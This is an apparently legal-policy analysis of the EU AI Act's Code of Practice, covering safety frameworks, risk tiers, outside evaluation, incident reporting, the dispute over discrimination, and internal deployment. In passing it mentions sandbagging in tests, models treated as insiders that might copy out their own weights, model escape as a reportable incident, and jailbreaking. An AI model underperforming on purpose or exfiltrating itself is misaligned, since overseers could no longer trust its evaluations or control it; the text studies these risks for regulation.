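Under the first commitment, Larkfield must have a Safety and Security Framework in place by 29 March, four weeks after the notification. A company releasing sooner would need it at least two weeks before release. The Framework describes how Larkfield will assess and reduce systemic risk. It sets the points during training at which staff will run quick tests, the levels of risk the company recognises, and the safeguards required at each level. In it, Larkfield must also forecast when one of its models will pass the highest level its models have reached so far, and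 disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence release decisions.

Larkfield writes and approves this document itself. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days but does not have to approve it. At least once a year after release, Larkfield must check whether the Framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it.

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a sample framework that can help companies draft their own. It is written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code's chapter. Some sections are placeholders, and METR warns that the sample may not fully adhere to the Code.

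### Finding and testing the risks

The second commitment is to identify the model's systemic risks. Every signatory must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Larkfield uses a broad list of risk types in an appendix to decide whether its model poses others. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as one in which someone with a little laboratory training uses the model to solve problems that would otherwise have stopped them.

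For the third commitment, analysis, Larkfield gathers background evidence from research, incident databases and expert interviews, then tests the model. The Code requires testers to put at least as much effort into drawing out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, for instance by giving the model tools or further training. They must also have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal reveals little about what the model knows, and they must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on purpose during a test. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most risks, and that a doctorate or three years' work in the field is a sign of a qualified tester.

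Larkfield uses the results to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate may be a probability and a sum in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Regulators will struggle to compare companies that choose different formats.

Both Larkfield and independent outside evaluators must test the model. Evaluators are not independent if they depend on Larkfield financially or if it controls their conclusions. Larkfield selects the evaluators and must explain its choice. If it searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified, it may proceed without them. It must then treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test for bioweapons capability, so this exception could be used regularly.

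After release, Larkfield must also give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning traces and its least restricted version. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Models that are "similarly safe"

Three months later, Larkfield wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version. Repeating the whole process would waste scarce testers' time, so the Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The September model can serve as the reference because it has been through the whole process and the AI Office has its report. The smaller model qualifies for lighter treatment of a given risk if Larkfield foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on quick benchmarks of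 general and dangerous capabilities, and no known difference between the two models would materially raise the risk.

The smaller model then needs no outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, Larkfield can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. Larkfield decides for itself whether the model qualifies and justifies the decision in writing to the AI Office. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, Larkfield has six months to find another reference model or put the smaller model through the full process.

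A frontier developer cannot use this route for its best model, because that model will score higher than any reference model. The route's weakness is that a model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

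### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The fourth commitment contains the decision that matters most. For each of the four compulsory risks, Larkfield must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For biological weapons it might choose these:

- Tier 1: the model helps a novice no more than textbooks and a search engine do.
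- Tier 2: novices with the model complete significantly more steps of a laboratory task than novices without it.
- Tier 3: the model helps trained specialists do things they could not otherwise do.

Suppose the tests put the model just below tier 2. Larkfield must allow a safety margin because its testers may have missed something and users may find better ways to prompt the model. It therefore treats the model as tier 2 and applies the safeguards its Framework prescribes for that tier. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict access or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so a bad enough result could require Larkfield to stop training.

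Neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure for acceptable risk. Larkfield chooses the tiers, the test that separates them and the margin, and must justify each choice. A rival could set a different threshold for tier 2 and reach the opposite decision about the same model. The AI Office can challenge Larkfield's reasoning, but it has no common standard for judging it.

### Safeguards and security

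The fifth commitment requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as "jailbreaking", which means phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals. Larkfield might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor conversations and limit the most sensitive functions to vetted customers. Which safeguards are enough depends on how it distributes the model. If it published the weights, anyone could remove the refusals with further training, and Larkfield could not retrieve the copies.

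The sixth commitment concerns model theft. Larkfield must state which attackers its security will withstand, and the Code requires these to include at least a group about as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. This minimum does not cover foreign intelligence services, but a company that expects them to be interested must plan for them too. Larkfield must also plan for insiders, including its own AI models. The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks on staff, and sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out. Larkfield may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

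A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. As stronger open models are released, more closed models become exempt.

### The Model Report and responsibility inside the company

Under the seventh commitment, Larkfield must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by 1 September. The report explains why Larkfield considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It gives the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the scores. It also compares the risk with and without safeguards, includes any available reports from outside evaluators, and describes how Larkfield expects to develop the model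 over the next six months.

Larkfield may redact the report only where national-security law compels it to, as it might for tests involving classified weapons knowledge. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and Larkfield sends a shorter interim version at once. Larkfield can release the model without waiting for an answer. Afterwards, it must update the report whenever something materially undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. It must also update the report at least every six months while the model is among the company's most capable and still changing.

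Under the eighth commitment, Larkfield must divide responsibility for these risks among named parts of the company. The Code presumes that it has done so properly if a board committee oversees the work, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create, a different executive monitors those risks, and an audit function checks the result. This presumption applies only to the Code's own measure and is separate from the presumption of conformity in Article 55. Larkfield must also provide staff and computing power for the work, and build a culture in which employees can raise concerns. One example in the Code is not punishing staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

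### Incidents and records

The ninth commitment defines "without undue delay" as fixed periods, which start when Larkfield learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved. Larkfield must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model's own escape with them | 5 days |
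| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

If attackers shut down a power station on 3 October and Larkfield discovers on 20 October that they used its model, the first report is due by 22 October. It covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what Larkfield is doing about it. A root-cause analysis can follow. Larkfield then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Near misses have no separate deadline, but Larkfield has to include relevant patterns of them in its incident reports. In the autumn of 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about real incidents.

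The tenth commitment requires Larkfield to keep technical descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and incident files for at least five. Larkfield must also publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see much less than the AI Office does.

### Whether the available tests are good enough

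Article 55 calls for standardised evaluation, which presupposes that standard tests exist. In an August 2025 paper, Prandi and colleagues checked whether popular public benchmarks could meet this need. They read the technical documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, and assembled six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions according to which of the Code's listed capabilities and behavioural tendencies each one tested. Of three language models tried as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It then labelled the whole set.

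On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliability, with some questions counted under both. Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones, and 5 concerned autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. The paper counts 844 questions as relevant to loss of control, but 813 of those fall under "misalignment", and most of the 813 test knowledge of ethical theory from philosophy exams.

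The finding is sound for these six benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence of what companies can do. The paper's survey shows OpenAI and Anthropic using tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the researchers left those tests out of their set. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR. The Code describes the listed capabilities as potential sources of risk and does not require a separate test for each. The final version of the Code lists 14 capabilities, while the paper uses 13 and lacks the one covering serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights.

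The study does rule out the easiest form of compliance, which is to give the AI Office a page of familiar benchmark scores. It also matters for the "similarly safe" exemption, which relies on quick benchmarks. Those benchmarks must measure the dangerous capability itself, and the public ones that Prandi and colleagues examined mostly do not.

### Agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, are harder to test in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. Months later, with better models and tools, it did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The harm was trivial, but the example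 is relevant to a Model Report because good results in one office did not predict the results in another.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes AI systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that agents undermine both assumptions. They think the Code handles some problems better than the Act. The Act gives little attention to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the Code calls for extensive measures against misuse and for cybersecurity. The Code also requires providers to consider the tools a model will foreseeably have, and to update their reports when new tools change what the model can do.

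That works best when the provider runs the agent itself. If a Danish logistics firm connects Larkfield's model to its ordering system and bank account, Larkfield may never learn the details. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to widen this gap in knowledge between model developers, the firms that build on their models and the firms that use the results. Post-market monitoring can narrow the gap only to the extent that customers and outside researchers pass information back.

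### What companies have put in their frameworks

Companies were writing safety frameworks before the Code existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with published policies in December 2025, including Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, but not Mistral, which had signed it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matched the safety measures in the Code's third draft with passages from the documents of more than a dozen companies. The Code largely formalised what leading companies already said they did. That makes the duties feasible, but it means signing may change less than the length of the chapter suggests.

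In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework written to match the Code and a Californian law. It covers the Code's four compulsory risks, along with model reporting and incident response. This gives the EU a document organised around its own rules, which makes supervision easier. The company's Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, remains the basis for its decisions and includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. The announcement does not show that the Code changed any decision about a model.

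In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. It judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its verdict is not neutral, but the Code itself covers these matters. A signatory falls short of the fourth commitment if its tiers have no measurable threshold, and of the eighth if it cannot say who decides.

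*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a more demanding comparison, scoring twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in other high-risk industries. This is useful because the Code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so a measure they all neglect could never qualify, even if it were normal in aviation or nuclear power. The Code often calls for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, but someone still has to establish what the state of the art is.

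### What comes from product law

Much of the chapter would be familiar to a maker of medical devices. It follows the usual sequence of product risk management, which is to identify hazards, estimate their likelihood and severity, reduce them, judge the remaining risk and monitor the product after sale. The ten-year period for keeping records and the reporting periods of two, ten and fifteen days match the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the same reporting periods appear in EU medical-device law. The freedom to define acceptable risk also has a precedent in ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to set their own criteria.

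Unlike the maker of a riskier device, Larkfield does not need a notified body's approval before release. Its outside evaluators test the model but do not decide whether Larkfield may release it, and the AI Office can receive the report on the day of release.

Other parts of the chapter have little precedent in product law. The Code addresses sandbagging, in which a model hides its capabilities during tests. Toy standards need no such rule because toys don't change their behaviour when inspected. The Code also treats the model itself as an insider that might steal from the developer, which manufacturers do not normally do with their products. A developer whose weights leak loses control of the model's safeguards, whereas a toymaker whose designs leak loses sales. The Code also has companies forecast the dangers of models they have not yet built, which product law rarely does, and send their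 evidence to a regulator unasked, while a toymaker would keep its file until an authority requested it.

Because no notified body is involved, almost all the evidence comes from the company being supervised. Civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in a November 2026 open letter that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, starting with how much compute a company has used and whether its evaluation results are accurate.

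## Which dangers the Code covers, and the dispute over fundamental rights

The Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) and gives examples in recital 110, but has no complete list. Drawing on both, the Code of Practice names four dangers that every company signing its Safety and Security chapter must assess, and sets out a procedure for finding others. The first draft, in November 2024, also included large-scale discrimination. By March 2025 the drafters had removed it from the compulsory list, and members of Parliament and civil-society groups accused them of rewriting the law.

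### The four named dangers

Recital 110 first lists broad harms, including major accidents, damage to public health and democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then covers dangers that "international approaches" had already identified when legislators wrote it. Three of the Code's four dangers closely follow this second group. The definitions below come from the final Code, which Zacherl reproduces.

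| Danger | Definition in the Code | Basis in recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents" | Lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Unintended problems of control; models that copy themselves or train other models |
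| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | Help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Disinformation that threatens democratic values |

Of the four dangers, harmful manipulation has the weakest basis in the recital, which mentions disinformation but not persuasion. The second part of the recital mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, but the final Code does not list any of these as a compulsory danger. In November 2024 the Commission gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk, alongside weapons and loss of control, in a question-and-answer document that IEU Monitoring (2024) copied. The recital supports all four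 dangers, but it does not explain why the list includes only those four.

### The search for other risks

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, starts from the five types of risk in the legal definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then lists the risks its model could pose, drawing on examples in the Code such as major accidents, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, and risks to privacy, non-discrimination and public mental health. It must consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

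Larkfield then decides which of these risks are systemic by applying the three conditions in the Act's definition, including that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It also considers whether the harm would be fast, hard to reverse or likely to set off other harms, but a risk can be systemic without these features.

This filter does not apply to the four named dangers. Suppose Larkfield's model ranks job applicants with Arabic names lower when a recruiter asks it to sort CVs. If models from three years ago did the same, Larkfield can argue that the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it from the assessment. It must describe its reasoning in the Model Report, so the AI Office can object. Larkfield cannot drop biological weapons in this way, even if it expects the tests to show little danger.

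The four named dangers always need measurable tiers, but Larkfield may use different criteria for any other risk it keeps if tiers are unsuitable.

### From six dangers to four

The Code's first draft had six types of systemic risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). It listed discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research as separate risks. It also defined manipulation broadly, to include election interference, loss of trust in the media and even the oversimplification of knowledge, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

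The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, reduced the six risks to five by moving automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", and added a separate group of "additional risks for consideration". In March 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs moved discrimination out of the compulsory group in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025). The final version followed on 10 July.

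| Danger | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as loss of human oversight | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
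| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory, if illegal | For potential consideration | Example in the required search |
| Privacy, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images | Not among the six | Signatories commit to considering them | For potential consideration | Examples in the required search |

Discrimination is the only danger that moved from the compulsory list to the optional one. Child sexual abuse material and intimate images were never compulsory. The demotion that critics described was a smaller change, in which companies had promised to consider these risks and considering them then became optional.

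Rights groups had been unhappy with the Code's treatment of discrimination even while companies were required to address it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, objected that the Code covered only "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination (CDT, 2024). It argued that the size requirement could lead companies to neglect small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect, and that it was not yet clear exactly how that law applied to AI models.

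### The protest of March 2025

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included members of four political groups, among them Parliament's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, as well as Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council under Spain's presidency. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), they complained that assessing risks to rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said negotiators had never intended. They warned that a provider could adopt extreme political positions or make foreign interference in elections easier without having to examine the consequences.

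Their main legal argument was that the drafters had confused the test for classifying a model with the list of risks to assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class. Once a model is in that class, they argued, its provider must assess every kind of risk in the definition, including risks to fundamental rights. The letter also cited case law that reserves essential rules to the EU's legislature.

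A wider group followed with *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), whose signatories included the children's-rights group 5Rights Foundation, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy. They pointed out that outside evaluators would look only at the risks a company had identified, so a company that left out discrimination would also keep it out of the independent assessment. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four working groups, also objected that the draft treated fundamental rights as optional.

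Rights advocates and safety advocates overlapped in this dispute. Neither letter asked the drafters to remove weapons or loss of control from the compulsory dangers, and the second letter's signatories included The Future Society and Pour Demain, two policy organisations that also work on the safety of advanced AI. The two causes still compete for resources, because each compulsory danger needs its own tiers, forecasts and qualified outside evaluators, who are scarce.

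### The drafters' reasons

Oliver and colleagues gave two reasons for the change in the third draft. They had limited the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they believed other parts of the Act and other EU laws dealt better with the risks they had removed. According to the civil-society letter, an accompanying explanation gave a third reason, that compliance would be easier if the Code followed safety frameworks that many companies already used.

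The first reason has good support in the Act's text. Article 55 requires providers to assess *systemic* risks, and Article 3(65) limits these to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators' letter quotes the later part of the definition, which names fundamental rights, but omits this opening condition. The enacted text matters more than what the negotiators intended. Their appeal to case law is also weak, because the judgment they cite concerned a binding Council decision on guarding sea borders, while the Code does not bind anyone who has not signed it.

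The condition does not always exclude discrimination, though. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research on how models treat speakers of African American English. Larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. One line of research on one dialect cannot settle the matter, but it describes a risk that grows with a model's capability, as the definition requires. If such evidence accumulated, the legal case for keeping discrimination off the compulsory list would be hard to defend.

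The second reason, that other laws deal with these risks better, is much weaker. CDT went through the laws that the drafters had mentioned:

- The General Data Protection Regulation concerns personal data, and its application to AI models was still unsettled.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from the largest platforms and search engines.
- The Digital Markets Act regulates a few very large "gatekeeper" companies and contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.
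- The AI Act's own high-risk rules apply to systems, and many products built on a general-purpose model are not high-risk.

A chatbot that advises women to ask for lower salaries than men could fall outside all of these rules. Nobody is using it to recruit staff, so it is probably not high-risk, and its provider may not run a large platform.

The position is little better when a product is high-risk. CDT notes that the provider of a high-risk system must manage only the risks it can reduce through design or technical information, and the provider of a recruitment tool usually cannot retrain the model inside it. The Lisbon company faced a similar problem under the 2021 draft, and legislators added Chapter V partly to solve it.

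The AI Omnibus has since widened the gap by postponing the high-risk rules, so the main alternative protection against discrimination by AI will be missing for longer than the Code's drafters expected.

The third reason probably explains the final list best, but it is a poor justification. The second draft listed "established practice" as a consideration, meaning whether companies or researchers had already shown that they could assess a risk. Leading companies had written their frameworks around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the civil-society letter, only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse content. Relying on existing practice made the Code workable, but it also let companies' earlier choices about what to test influence which dangers they would have to assess.

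A better practical argument for separating the dangers is that a company can measure whether a model helps a novice complete more steps of a laboratory task and set a threshold for holding it back. Discrimination has no similar threshold because it builds up over thousands of ordinary decisions. But the drafters could have kept discrimination compulsory without requiring tiers for it, since the final Code already allows other criteria where tiers do not fit.

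### Objections from industry

In the spring of 2025, companies complained publicly more about the volume of work than about the choice of dangers. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve industry associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and its reporting duties too heavy. A longer compulsory list of dangers would have added to those duties.

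Some people suspected political motives. Fortune (2025) reported that American AI companies had increased their lobbying, and that the lawmakers feared the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. Independent experts, not Commission officials, wrote the draft, and their legal reason is plausible on its own. But they also wanted companies to sign, and dropping a danger that most company frameworks left out made that easier.

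Industry could also object that the Code goes beyond the Act. The strongest evidence is that the Code's examples of risks to search for include non-human welfare, which neither the Act's definition of systemic risk nor recital 110 mentions. The objection is less convincing for loss of control, because the recital mentions problems of control directly. The definition covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so it can include dangers that have not yet caused harm, although critics such as Carey regard most harms attributed to these models as speculative.

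### What the final version restored

Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list after the protest, but other parts of the Code changed. The third draft had described the other risks as types for "potential consideration". The final Code requires companies to search for such risks and to draw on its examples when they do. It added concentration of power and public mental health to those examples. It also added serious, persistent infringement of fundamental rights to the model capabilities that companies must consider as possible sources of risk. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Benifei and another member of Parliament, Michael McNamara, welcomed the result as a compromise but worried about how it would work in practice.

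The drafters still held to their narrow reading of the Act. In a statement published with the final version, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That clarification would make it easier for companies to leave out discrimination and privacy when they search for risks.

The search may achieve little, as sexual images made without consent show. Hacker and colleagues describe the mass production of such images by xAI's model, Grok, on the social network X as a nearly perfect example of a systemic risk that arises when a model is built into a platform. xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter, but a company could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because less advanced models can also make these images. The Omnibus ban on AI that generates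 such images applies however advanced the model is, and it is more suitable because this harm does not need to be weighed against benefits.

### Manipulation and the consumer

Of the dangers the Code names, harmful manipulation is the closest to consumer protection, but its definition moved away from consumers during drafting. The third draft covered distortion that leads people to "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", which resembles the wording of EU law on unfair commercial practices. It also gave large-scale fraud as an example and referred to the Act's ban on manipulative AI. The final definition omits all of this and concentrates on strategic influence over large populations or powerful people, and on harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

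The definition still covers some harms to consumers. A criminal group that used a model to hold thousands of personalised conversations with pensioners and persuade them to transfer their savings would be distorting behaviour through large-scale deception. The definition also still includes exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as age or disability. A shop's chatbot that pushes customers towards expensive insurance is much less likely to be covered, since its provider could call this ordinary salesmanship. False medical advice given by mistake falls outside the definition, even if it injures many people, because it involves no strategy.

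In the law's strictest tier, the dangers that must always have measurable limits are mostly catastrophic, while discrimination, privacy and ordinary harm to users are covered only if a company judges that they qualify. This is surprising for a law that legislators justified by safety, fundamental rights and trust in products. If consumer framing had determined what the Code covers, the priorities would probably have been reversed. The definition's focus on the most advanced models, the drafters' expertise and companies' existing frameworks had more influence.

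Most of the AI Act's protection for consumers is meant to come from its rules on AI systems. The Code also protects individuals through incident reporting, which covers harm to a single person whether or not one of the four dangers caused it. But this duty begins only after someone has been hurt.

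## When the duties start: market placement, internal use and research

The Code's commitments carry legal weight only for models that the Act covers, and the Act normally covers a model once its provider first supplies it on the EU market. Product law has good reasons for starting there, but they fit a toy better than a model that can break into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it.

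### Why product law waits for a sale

A toymaker's prototype can usually hurt only the people in the workshop. Workplace law protects them, and other laws cover fires and pollution, so product law need not apply until a toy leaves the factory. A sale is easy to prove because it has a date and an invoice, and waiting for it spares inventors the paperwork for designs they abandon. The treaty basis also supports this starting point, because a product that nobody supplies does not cross a border.

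A toymaker that sells a toy must have designed and tested it properly, and an authority can ask for the records of that earlier work. But if a prototype starts a fire that destroys the workshop and the company drops the design, the company has not broken toy-safety law.

Much of the danger from an AI model can come before it is sold. A thief can steal the weights as soon as training ends, and staff can use the model to write code or train its successor long before any customer sees it. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

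Testing adds its own danger because the Code has companies test a version of a model with as few safeguards as possible, and developers run most of these tests before release. A company that follows the Code therefore runs its least restrained version before product law would normally apply. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft, as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

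Market placement can also trigger duties for people who pose little danger. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post their models online alongside their papers may come under the Act, although legislators meant to exclude scientific research. A university group could have duties for a modest model it has published, while a company has none for a far more capable one it has not released.

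### What the Act provides

Six provisions bear on when the model duties begin, and they do not fit together easily.

| Provision | Content | Effect on an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | Applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service there | Outside, unless something else counts as market placement |
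| Article 2(6) | Excludes systems and models that a developer builds specifically for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else | Outside, if research is its only purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before market placement or putting into service, except testing in real-world conditions | Outside during testing |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement out of the definition of a general-purpose model | Outside during development |
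| Recital 97 | Exempts purely internal use under certain conditions, but says systemic-risk models should "always" have the relevant duties | Disputed |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks from development as well as from sale and use | Suggests that the duties cover it |

*Recital 97*, reproduced on the unofficial website EU AI Act, gives the legislators' fullest explanation of when the duties on models start. They apply once a provider has placed a model on the market. A model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The duties do not apply to a company's own model used in purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence says that systemic-risk models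 "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The position of that sentence is the best textual argument that a company cannot use the internal-process exemption for a systemic-risk model. An opponent would answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply after market placement, and that a recital cannot override an article. The recital and Article 3(63) also differ on research. The recital excludes models used before market placement for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, but the article's exclusion omits the word "sole". An unreleased model that a company uses for both experiments and everyday programming therefore falls outside the recital's exclusion, but may still fit the article's.

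Article 55(1)(b) is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), because the first covers risks from development and the second excludes development before release. "Development" in Article 55(1)(b) could mean later work on a model already on the market, such as further training for an update, but that would leave out the original training. A more natural reading is that the duty arises at release and covers everything that went before, so a provider that trained its model recklessly is in breach on the day it releases the model. On this reading, a company whose model caused a disaster in training and never reached the market would not have broken Chapter V.

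The Commission goes further, telling Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main phase of training, until the company retires the model. Its 2025 guidelines define the lifecycle the same way. The notification rule supports this reading because it can apply months before release. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and Article 2(8) would mean little for the largest models if the Act already covered all their development.

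The passages Pistillo quotes from the Safety and Security chapter call for measures during development, before market placement, and commit signatories to continue development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the chapter, but their promises cannot extend the Act to a model outside its scope. Pistillo warns against confusing a provider's pre-release duties for a model it will sell with the question of whether the Act covers a model it never sells.

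### Models used only inside the company

AI companies call in-house use of their own models "internal deployment". California's law on frontier models expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from it. The AI Act does not mention internal deployment. Pistillo, in a chapter of a legal commentary on the Act, considers it an open question whether the Act covers it, but leans towards the view that it does.

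The most direct argument that internal use counts as market placement starts from the definitions. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and "making available" includes supplying it for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. This wording doesn't require an outside customer. Pistillo adds that the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, treats any business-related context as commercial, and that the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of market placement.

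Pistillo himself has doubts about this argument. Few people would say that a company places a model on the market by giving it to its own engineers. The Act has a separate term, "putting into service", for supplying an AI system for the provider's own use, and the broad reading would leave little difference between that and placing on the market. Article 2(1)(a) applies "putting into service" only to systems, which looks like a decision to leave in-house models out, although legislators may simply not have thought about them.

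Pistillo finds an argument based on AI systems more persuasive. A model needs an interface, tools and access to files to be useful to staff, and adding these makes it part of a system. If the company gives that system to staff in Europe, it puts the system into service "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market, and Chapter V applies. Pistillo argues that any other result would distort enforcement, because the Act would cover an in-house system built on a narrow model but not one built on the most capable model available.

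The point about distortion is weaker than it looks, because the Act's requirements for systems depend on what people use them for. An in-house research assistant is rarely high-risk, so covering it would usually require very little of the company. The rest of the argument depends on a recital and on use in the EU. If everyone with access works in California, there is no own use in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers when people in the Union use a system's output, and Pistillo suggests that research results shared with European colleagues could qualify. But this provision concerns systems and would not trigger the Chapter V duties for general-purpose models.

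A company could also claim the exemption in Article 2(6) by arguing that it uses its in-house model only for research. On Pistillo's narrow reading, the company must have built the model specifically for scientific research and use it for nothing else, so a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department does not qualify. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the product enters service or reaches the market.

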